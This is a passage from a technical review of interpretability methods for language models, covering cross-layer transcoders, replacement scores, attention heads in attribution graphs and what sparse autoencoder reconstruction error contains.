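Several groups have since trained CLTs for open models. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found that CLTs recover interesting structure, with hints that they may break a mechanism down differently from the way the model does. *circuit-tracer* provides CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and per-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe CLT circuits as sparser but note that CLTs are harder to train.

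In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, reports higher scores on the same two models. It also makes training more practical. A CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer took 17 hours to train on eight GPUs.

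| Model | Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, one prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 18L, one prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 (Lindsey and colleagues) | Per-layer, with skip connections | 0.723 | – |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B (*CLT-Forge*) | CLT | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The table doesn't show that CLTs improved from 0.61 to 0.8 in a year, because the models are different, GPT-2's smallest version has only 12 layers, and scores rise when more features are active per token. Even a per-layer transcoder for GPT-2 scores higher than the CLT for 18L. Reconstruction error in one model is evidently a poor guide to graph scores in another. The dictionaries in *CLT-Forge* explain only 70–80% of the variance, less than the best one for 18L, yet their replacement scores are higher.

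Lindsey and colleagues' comparisons within one model are more informative. They added skip connections, which are dense linear paths from an MLP block's input to its output. This reduced the reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score in GPT-2. A linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers, and that part of its output does not add to the score. They then trained a per-layer transcoder with skip connections to preserve the model's predictions as well as its MLP outputs. With all the transcoders in place and no error nodes, the KL divergence from the original predictions fell substantially, from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance hardly changed, from 22.6% to 23%, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

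So features can become better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own while their share of influence in the graph falls slightly. Running the model without error nodes tests what the features can do alone. The replacement score measures their share of influence in a graph that still includes the errors, and it counts supporting and opposing contributions alike. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that features alone would recover 80% of the behaviour.

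The prompt also affects the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used features that describe a whole conversation turn instead of one token, and calculated both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Both scores were higher for longer conversations. The cause is unknown, but longer conversations may spread the computation over more features. Comparing dictionaries therefore requires using the same prompts as well as the same model.

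Some later work also uses the same names for different quantities. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), both scores describe a small graph in which only features in a named group count as explained. Everything else, including ordinary readable features, lowers the scores. A score of 0.6 there could therefore describe a much better explanation than a score of 0.6 for a full graph.

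Another option is to change what the graph explains. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studied how a reasoning model differs from the base model it was trained from. Sparse features added to the base model approximate that difference. The graphs explain text generated by this modified base model, so they don't need error nodes. They leave out the remaining difference between the modified model and the reasoning model, so graphs of the reasoning model's own text would need error nodes.

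### When errors hide the part that matters

Average scores can also hide complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for harmful software, disguised with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not trace how the model had recognised the request. This was probably because the text was very unlike most of the CLT's training data. The case was extreme, but Lindsey and colleagues also report that there are often too many error nodes to trace the circuits they care about.

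A graph can also have the opposite problem, with features that carry plenty of influence that has little to do with the question. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate the word "accountant". Their per-layer transcoder graphs contained features for the planned word, and ablating them made the correct "an" less likely. Yet these features carried only a small share of the influence from the prompt to the output. Much of the rest probably ran through features that promote an article, whether "a" or "an".

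A graph could therefore lose the planning features to its error nodes and still have a high replacement score. The 2024 agreement experiments avoided part of this problem by measuring the difference between two verbs, so anything that promoted both verbs equally cancelled out. Attribution graphs usually explain the output token itself, so grammar that favours both "a" and "an" counts too. The library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues can also trace the difference between two tokens. A replacement score for that difference would better measure how much of the choice between "a" and "an" the features explain.

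## Attention heads in feature circuits

An attribution graph built from transcoders has no nodes for attention heads. A transcoder reads and writes at a single token position, so heads must carry any information that moves between positions, and the graph reflects this only in the strength of the edges between features. A graph with few nodes can therefore depend on many uncounted heads. The graph also treats attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why heads attend to particular positions, which on some prompts is what most needs explaining.

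### What a head moves and where it looks

A head has two parts. The query-key part (QK) sets how much the head attends to each token, and the output-value part (OV) sets what it copies from there. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the current position and $x_k$ the stream at an earlier one. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the head computes a score for each pair of positions,

$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k,$$

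and turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{qk}$ that sum to 1. It then adds $\alpha_{qk} W_{OV}\,x_k$ to the current position for every $k$.

If the weights $\alpha_{qk}$ stay fixed, the head's output is linear in $x_k$. Ge, Zhu and colleagues used this linearity in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) to build a linear graph from transcoders and the OV parts of heads, and interpreted the important attention patterns in a separate step. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns. Their graphs show what information heads move but not why they attend to particular positions.

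### One edge, many heads

For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^\top J_\ell\; e_t, \qquad J_\ell = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\ \prod_{i \in p} \pi_i.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. Each path from source to target has one step per layer. A step $\pi_i$ either stays in the residual stream and changes nothing, or goes through one head and multiplies by that head's attention weight and OV matrix.

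The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, which gives it 13 options. Over three layers that makes $13^3 = 2{,}197$ paths, all but one of which use at least one head, and this ignores the different tokens a path can visit on the way. The graph adds all these paths into a single edge, so an edge with a weight of 2 looks the same whether one head contributes 2 or forty heads contribute 0.05 each.

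Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, measured how many attention heads contribute to an edge in a feature graph of GPT-2 small. They recomputed the edge with one head blocked and took the difference as that head's share, so a path through two heads counts towards both. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the output "small". It took more than 40 of the model's 144 heads to account for 80% of that connection. The graph's cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score above 0.8, so a high score doesn't rule out a long tail of heads in a single connection.

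Draye and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 with sparse attention. They added a gate for every pair of tokens in every head and trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original's (3.50 compared with 3.48). Only 0.22% of the gates stayed open. In this model, five heads carried 80% of the edge from "large" to "small". Over ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads.

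Circuits made of heads shrank too. When copying one sequence of letters, 61 heads accounted for 90% of the original model's preference for the right letter, compared with 9 in the sparse model. Across the other tasks, in GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model, the number of heads fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5. As with the weight-sparse models, the circuits shrank because the model changed, not because it was described differently. But the result suggests that a model can predict text about as well as the original without much of the tail of heads.

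### Two graphs that skip the interesting step

Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts on which frozen attention made the graph nearly useless. In the first, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier mention to the output, so it shows only that the model produced "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier. The model copied "Sally" rather than another word in the text because "Aunt" came before it, and this affects the output through the QK part.

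The second is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features on and just after the letter B in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation determines which option the heads attend to.

Error nodes don't reveal either failure, because the frozen attention patterns are exact copies of the model's own. The graph omits the influence that runs through QK, and would do so even with a perfect dictionary for the MLP blocks. Because this influence isn't in the graph, it lowers neither the replacement score nor the completeness score.

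### Attributing attention to pairs of features

To fill this gap, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of SAE features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the score gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{\,q} f_j^{\,k}\,\big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{terms with a constant or an error},$$

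where $f_i^{\,q}$ and $f_j^{\,k}$ are feature activations at the two positions and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Each term shows how much one feature at the current token and one at the earlier token raise or lower the score together. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 such pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, so the method has a potentially very long tail of its own.

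The attention a position gets also depends on the scores at other positions, so its own score doesn't fully explain the pattern. If two positions both score 3, each gets half the attention. Lowering one score to 1 raises the other position's share to 88%, although its own score is still 3. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, but they have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

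They also needed to know which heads carry each edge. Because the number of paths grows so fast, they replaced the transcoders with an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no path can pass through more than one head. The part of an edge that runs through attention is then a short sum,

$$\sum_{h} a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\,v_s\big)\,\alpha_h(p_s, p_t),$$

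with one term, called a head loading, for each head in the layer. $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV matrix, and $\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$ is its attention from the target's position to the source's.

This choice makes edges through the MLP blocks nonlinear, and the graph loses the short paths that made cross-layer transcoders attractive. Kamath and colleagues had tried two alternatives that replace or reconstruct attention outputs, but errors built up in the residual stream and error nodes dominated the graphs.

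The new graphs show the missing step in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. One set of heads moves information about "Aunt" onto the following token, "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the QK part of the relevant heads, made the model stop repeating the name and predict generic aunt names instead.

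For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the answer respond to "correct answer" features on the correct option. They always do so, but more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The source of the "correct answer" features is only partly clear, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

A third example shows that which heads carry the information can matter more than the features at either end. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, fairly similar features on the word "banana" contribute to the answer, but different heads carry them. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they clash, a difference that summing over heads would hide. Scaling the output of a single head from either group could flip the answer.

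The results on concentration are mixed. Kamath and colleagues say that small sets of heads are behind these edges, and almost all the strong edges from "Aunt" to "Sally" run through the same heads. But the intervention on "Sally" covered roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Feature pairs are also less concentrated than the simple stories suggest. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue", matches on "Mary" and on names of aunts contribute independently to the score, along with several other kinds of pair. There is no count of the pairs or heads needed to reach 90%.

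In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a shorter description of the same scores. They split a head's query-key space into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. Scores are high when the features of both tokens align within one of these parts.

### Is one behaviour spread over many heads?

Attention superposition is the idea that behaviours are spread across attention heads, as concepts seem to be spread across neurons. If it is right, analysing heads one at a time could mislead, because each head would hold only part of any one behaviour, mixed with parts of other behaviours.

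In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for superposition across attention heads in an 18-layer model using multi-token transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads at one token and writes at another, and its attention pattern is a learned mixture of the original heads' patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the features looked less coherent. Some of this gap could arise because a mixture has more freedom to fit the data. The researchers call the result a moderate update towards superposition and ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

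Attention may also be spread over layers. One SAE trained on the values (the information available for heads to move) from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same combined error. Both results suggest that a good feature basis can shorten the description of attention by merging what several heads do.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced an attention layer with Lorsa, which has thousands of small heads that each write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, a layer with 12 heads becomes about 6,000 of these units, and only the 64 most active contribute at each token. They counted the original heads behind each unit directly, by finding the smallest number that supply over 90% of its output.

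| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| More than 3 | about 1/8 |

About half the units combine work from several heads. One unit that predicts a repeated "you", for instance, draws almost equally on two heads. (The main text gives the share spread over multiple heads as about 25%, which fits only the units that need three or more.) The other half each describe part of one head, so they cannot shorten a circuit by merging heads.

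A whole behaviour can be more concentrated than this. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to repeating an earlier sequence. One head had an effect of 4.00, the next largest effect was 0.89, and many other heads had small effects in both directions. The count also depends on the range of text. Heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset, according to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread on a tool for inspecting heads.

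### Sparse replacements for attention

Lorsa turns attention into a set of nodes that people can inspect. He et al. found these nodes about as interpretable as SAE features. For "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three nodes retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more nodes retrieve 62 in the same way.

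Lorsa's units explain attention clearly, but the explanation isn't obviously shorter. A layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads, while its Lorsa replacement has 64 active units at each token. A head that copies any repeated word may also become many units, since each unit writes in only one direction. Lorsa has separate units for repeated last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Any one prompt needs only a few of these, but a circuit for copying in general would need them all. The long tail could then consist of units used across different prompts, instead of heads used within one prompt.

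The QK part is harder to decompose this way. He et al. lost accuracy when they gave the units fewer QK dimensions than the original heads, so groups of 64 units in Pythia-160M share one set of QK weights. Jermyn et al. tried to reproduce attention patterns with pairs of matching query and key features, each reading a single direction. About 1,000 features for continuing repeated patterns accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, but it was poor unless many features were active at once. They suspect that a reasonable number of such simple pairs may not be enough.

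Replacing attention also introduces error. Frozen heads reproduce their outputs exactly, but Lorsa left about 11% of the variance unexplained in Pythia-160M. A graph that uses Lorsa needs error nodes for the attention layers as well as the MLP blocks. It could therefore have a lower replacement score than a graph with frozen attention, even though it explains more of the model.

SAEs on attention outputs are easier to train and show the layer and token where the attention acts. Jermyn and colleagues found them moderately useful in attribution graphs, but less so than expected, because the new features were often easy to guess or similar to those already in the graph. These SAEs also don't explain attention patterns. A version with features that write to several layers reduced the error for a given number of active features and made the graphs somewhat simpler.

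In February 2026, OpenMOSS announced complete replacement models in *Llamascopium*, its software library for this research. These models combine transcoders with Lorsa, replacing both the MLP blocks and the attention layers with sparse units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention unit is a node, and selecting it shows the features and pairs of features that contribute most to its attention. The same graph therefore shows what a unit moves and where it attends. But a Lorsa unit learns its own QK weights, so the explanation applies to the replacement, and further experiments are needed to show that the original heads attend for the same reasons.

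### Counting features and heads together

Head circuits and feature graphs leave out different parts of the model. The 26-head circuit for indirect objects left the MLP blocks running unchanged, while a transcoder graph takes its attention patterns from the original run without counting them toward its size. Each head in a head circuit also covers both QK and OV. We would therefore learn little about which description is shorter by comparing 26 heads with, say, 50 features.

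A fair comparison would count the feature circuit's features, its error nodes and every distinct head needed to carry the edges between them. The total depends heavily on how many heads the edges share. Suppose a graph of GPT-2 small keeps 30 features, and each edge between positions needs 40 heads. If all the edges use the same 40 heads, the description has 70 parts, but if they use different ones, it could include all 144 of the model's heads and have 174 parts. The comparison should also either count the feature pairs that set the heads' attention or use the same frozen attention patterns for both descriptions. The head circuit's count would have to include the MLP blocks or neurons it relies on.

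Both circuits would then need to pass the same test, such as reproducing 90% of the behaviour on the same prompts with everything else ablated. Draye and colleagues come closest to this, since they count heads for whole tasks and for the edges of feature graphs in the same model. But explaining 90% of an edge is not the same as explaining 90% of the behaviour, and the two counts come from different methods.

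Freezing attention patterns during the test can change the result considerably. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, other heads seemed to compensate when the researchers intervened, much like the backup name movers. When the researchers froze the patterns of those other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads.

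## What reconstruction error contains and how it responds to intervention

Attribution graphs freeze their error nodes as well as their attention patterns, so each error node keeps its value from the original prompt even when the features around it change. How serious this is depends on what the error contains. A larger dictionary will turn features that the current one has not learned into readable nodes, but if the error contains anything else, part of the tail will stay unreadable however large dictionaries become. The evidence points to a mixture. Experiments on small models also show that the error can change a great deal when a single feature changes.

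Researchers often call the unexplained part dark matter, but Shi and colleagues point out that the term covers at least three quantities. It can mean the variance a dictionary misses, the influence that starts at a graph's error nodes, or the prompts a graph fails to explain. For the third, Anthropic researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. No formula converts one quantity into another. Most experiments on the contents of the error measure variance.

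### How much of the error a linear map predicts

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of an SAE's error they could predict from the activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations.

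Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$ to predict the error vector and a single vector $a$ to predict its squared length:

$$B = \arg\min_{B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx - e \rVert^2, \qquad a = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big(a \cdot x - \lVert e \rVert^2\big)^2.$$

Both fits also included a constant. They used 150,000 activations for fitting and the other 97,000 for testing.

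A linear map is a sensible test because it can recover features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose $x = 3v_1 + 2v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the dictionary contains only $v_1$. The error is $2v_2$, and multiplying $x$ by $v_2v_2^\top$ gives the right error for any amounts of the two features. A linear map cannot reproduce the error if the dictionary contains $v_1$ but ignores amounts below 1. As the amount of $v_1$ rises from 0 to 0.8 and then to 3, the error goes from 0 to $0.8v_1$ and back to 0, which no linear map can match, even with a constant added.

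Depending on the SAE, the matrix predicted 15–72% of the variance of the error vector. It did worse for wider SAEs and for those with more active features, as expected if these SAEs had learned more of the missing features. It predicted 70–95% of the variance of the error's squared length, doing worst in the first few and last few layers. Shi and colleagues caution that the figures for the error vector are unweighted averages over its coordinates, so they are not shares of the total variance.

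Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but the matrix did more than correct their length. If the error were only a difference in length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the two.

They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. The share of variance that neither the SAE nor the matrix explains is

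$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big).$$

In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active features, the nonlinear share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, so all the improvement came from lower linear error. In the other layers examined, the nonlinear share fell somewhat with larger dictionaries, although few SAEs were available for those layers. Allowing more features to be active reduced it in every layer examined.

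Large SAEs also failed on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error there. A larger dictionary therefore seems to reduce error slightly while the same passages stay hard, so switching to one may not help much with a circuit on those passages.

### Three possible ingredients

To interpret these results, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part with no sparse description, such as noise. If the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features, its error is

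$$e = \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \mathrm{Introduced}(x).$$

The sum contains the features the dictionary hasn't learned, each with a direction $y_i$ and an amount $w_i$. The last term contains the dictionary's mistakes about features it has learned. A larger dictionary can turn only the features in the sum into readable nodes.

This model explains why the error's length is so predictable. Suppose the features are at right angles and each missing feature is either inactive or active at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of the missing features' part of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active ones. This sum equals $a \cdot x$, where $a$ is the sum of $s_i y_i$ over all the missing features, so it is a linear function of $x$.

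Engels and colleagues assume that no linear map can predict the mistakes the SAE introduces, so the nonlinear error consists mostly of these mistakes, and the linear error consists of unlearned features and the dense part. They tested this on artificial data by treating SAE reconstructions as if they were activations, hiding some of the features and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But the method failed on data built from random directions, so it depends on real features having the same structure as those in the SAE.

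They also split the real error of a Gemma 2 9B SAE into linear and nonlinear parts, which were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and had features that were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear part were mostly unlearned sparse features, an SAE might be expected to explain more than 46% of it.

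The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear one. So a circuit without error nodes omits something the model uses, whether or not a larger dictionary could recover it.

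### The floor in SAE scaling

OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao had found in 2024 that SAE error is best described by a power law plus a constant. As the dictionary grows, the error falls towards the constant instead of zero. Shi and colleagues give the fit that Engels and colleagues obtained for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where $n$ is the number of features:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

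The values below follow from this formula.

| Features in the dictionary | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| 1 billion | 19% |
| No limit | 18.6% |

Halving the distance to the floor takes about nine times as many features. If the floor is real, error nodes will never disappear from circuits built with this kind of dictionary. An error with 18.6% of the variance is a large vector, typically about 43% as long as the activation's deviation from its average.

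The floor is an extrapolation, though, and Shi and colleagues stress that nobody has proved such a limit exists. The known mathematics of superposition doesn't imply one either. The OpenAI researchers suspected that activations have an unstructured part, and tested SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. Error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.04 on the noise and −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, ten times as many features reduce the error by about 9% on noise and 45% on real activations. The error from a noise-like part would therefore look almost constant, even if it kept shrinking very slowly.

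The fit also applies only to SAEs with about 60 active features. Given enough active features, a suitable dictionary could reproduce any activation exactly, so the floor is partly a result of limiting their number. A strict limit then leaves the tail in the error, where nobody can interpret it, while a looser limit turns some of it into additional nodes.

Curved features involve a similar choice. Language models appear to represent days of the week and months on circles. Suppose a dictionary covers a circle with $N$ evenly spaced directions and uses only the nearest one at a time. The worst squared error is $\sin^2(\pi/N)$, which is 15% for 8 features and 0.2% for 64. The larger dictionary nearly eliminates the error, and a circuit for one prompt still needs only one feature, but a circuit that covers the whole circle needs all 64. Four features, one for each direction along two perpendicular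 axes, would reproduce every point exactly with at most two active at a time.

Real SAE dictionaries seem to use many features to represent a curved concept. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues, who tested five SAE designs on curved concepts such as years in Llama 3.1 8B. The variance explained kept rising as they allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was far above the dimension of the space containing the curve.

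Larger dictionaries also rearrange what smaller ones had learned. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, choosing features unlike any in the smaller one. This reduced the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But many of the larger SAE's other features were narrower versions of ones the smaller SAE already had. These can lengthen a circuit that covers many prompts without recovering much of the error.

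### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

Wes Gurnee found evidence in 2024 that an SAE's error is not mostly noise. In GPT-2 small, replacing a residual-stream activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much, in KL divergence, as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. If the error were mostly noise, the two changes should have had similar effects.

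Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, but argued that the random directions were a poor baseline. Random directions spread evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the model's predictions depended on only 50 of the dimensions, about 7% of a random vector's squared length would lie in those 50.

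For a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim moved each activation along the difference between two others, which were either real activations or random vectors with the same averages and correlations. On about 2 million tokens, the damage was now generally close to that of the SAE's error. In layer 6 the two were nearly equal, whatever the SAE's sparsity, but the match was much less consistent across layers. Engels and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the effect disappears, which is therefore a little too strong.

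Engels and colleagues also cite an earlier reply by Heimersheim and Mendel, which used directions from the original activation towards another one as its baseline. Lee and Heimersheim consider that baseline flawed because moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original. This changes the output more than an ordinary move of the same length, so the SAE looks better by comparison.

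The better baseline helps explain why SAE errors are so harmful, but it doesn't make them less so. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of features that the model uses. An SAE's error then does about as much damage as a random mixture of real features, and much more than evenly spread noise. This fits the view that a good part of the error is information the model uses, even if people can't interpret it.

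A realistic mixture of SAE features may still lack a property of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations made by adding up SAE features. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output. The artificial ones had no such plateaus, even when their features had realistic statistics and geometry.

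As with the SAEs for Pythia-70M, the size of an error is a poor measure of its importance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 Anthropic experiment that split a concept's activation into two parts. One part, a combination of 16 directions chosen for their effect on the model's later words, typically contained only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part with that of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remaining part.

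### Attempts to reduce the error

A better search for active features reduces reconstruction error only slightly. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B but replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower method that picks features one by one to improve the reconstruction. With the same number of active features, it reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error came mainly from the encoder picking the wrong features, a better search should have reduced it more. The limit on the number of active features could still be responsible, because gradient pursuit had the same limit.

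Earlier features can predict some of the error. Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps from the reconstructions of the preceding attention, MLP and residual-stream SAEs to the error at layer 20. Each map predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total. This could give error nodes a few incoming edges, so that a trace doesn't have to stop there, but most of the error would still have no known cause.

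Training SAEs on a narrower subject reduces the error more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone and compared them with the general-purpose SAEs of Gemma Scope. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. This is good evidence that some of the general SAEs' linearly predictable error consists of features they could have learned with more capacity for medicine. However, SAEs trained this way are of little use for circuits outside their subject.

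One can also train a dictionary to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features for one high-variance direction that had no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve predictions used two. Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of such SAEs are typically larger but do less damage. This is the right trade for circuits, because a circuit doesn't need to explain errors that don't affect the output.

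However, the features of these SAEs affected GPT-2's output no more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs did, although one might expect them to. Shi and colleagues also note that SAEs trained only on the predictions learn different features from one random seed to the next. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers made the features more consistent across seeds.

### Features at the cutoff

The results so far describe reconstruction error in an unmodified model, but a circuit is a claim about what happens when something changes. Li tested this with TopK SAEs for three small Pythia models by changing one feature and observing the SAE one layer later.

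A TopK SAE first gives every feature a score and then keeps the $k$ largest positive ones. Write $p_j$ for the score of feature $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the $i$-th largest score. If the scores near the cutoff are positive, the margin of feature $j$ is

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \theta_{k+1} & \text{if the SAE keeps } j,\\ p_j - \theta_k & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

A feature's margin is how far its score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the selection. A feature with a margin of −0.1 is inactive, but would become active if its score rose by slightly more than 0.1.

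Suppose an SAE keeps two features per activation, and its dictionary includes the orthogonal directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. The activation is $5v_1 + 2v_2 + 1.9v_3$, and a change earlier in the model lowers the coefficient of $v_2$ by 0.15.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | $5v_1 + 2v_2 + 1.9v_3$ | $5v_1 + 1.85v_2 + 1.9v_3$ |
| Features kept | $5v_1 + 2v_2$ | $5v_1 + 1.9v_3$ |
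| Error | $1.9v_3$ | $1.85v_2$ |

The activation has hardly changed, but one feature has dropped from 2 to 0, another has jumped from 0 to 1.9, and the error is entirely different. The example also shows that an error can consist of a feature that the dictionary already contains but that is left out because only $k$ features can be active. Adding more features to the dictionary would not remove this kind of error, but raising $k$ to 3 would, though it would also add a node.

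In real SAEs, such swaps followed 74–89% of Li's ablations of a single feature. In those cases, the features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in feature activations. Reducing a feature by 10% changed the selection in only 19–25% of cases, while multiplying it by four did so in 95–99%. Steering experiments often need multipliers that large.

An ordinary attribution graph misses all these swaps. Li's corrected version, the margin graph, selects again after adding the predicted changes:

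$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

Nearly all of the margin graph's gain in accuracy over the ordinary graph came from recalculating the cutoff. On the main Pythia-70M pair, the median relative error over three intervention strengths combined was 0.564 for the ordinary graph and 0.033 for the margin graph. A version that tracked every score but kept the old cutoff still had an error of 0.516.

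The margin graph's advantage shrinks when several features change together, because the predicted scores become less accurate. When Li removed all 16 active features at a position, the margin graph (0.670) did slightly worse than the ordinary one (0.631). Rerunning the model gives the exact answer, and on a data-centre GPU it was also faster than building either graph.

SAEs with a plain ReLU, which keep every positive score, largely avoid the problem because a feature that becomes active starts near zero instead of jumping to the cutoff. In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, removing a feature pushed another across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings made up only 5% of the squared change. But the ReLU SAE had about 87 active features per token, compared with 16 for the TopK SAE on the same model and layer, and it still left more variance unexplained. The two SAEs came from different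 training set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that predictable features may require a longer list of features.

### When the error moves too

The margin graph predicted features better, but it was worse at predicting the model's output on Li's subject–verb agreement prompts, such as "The author near the cabinets".

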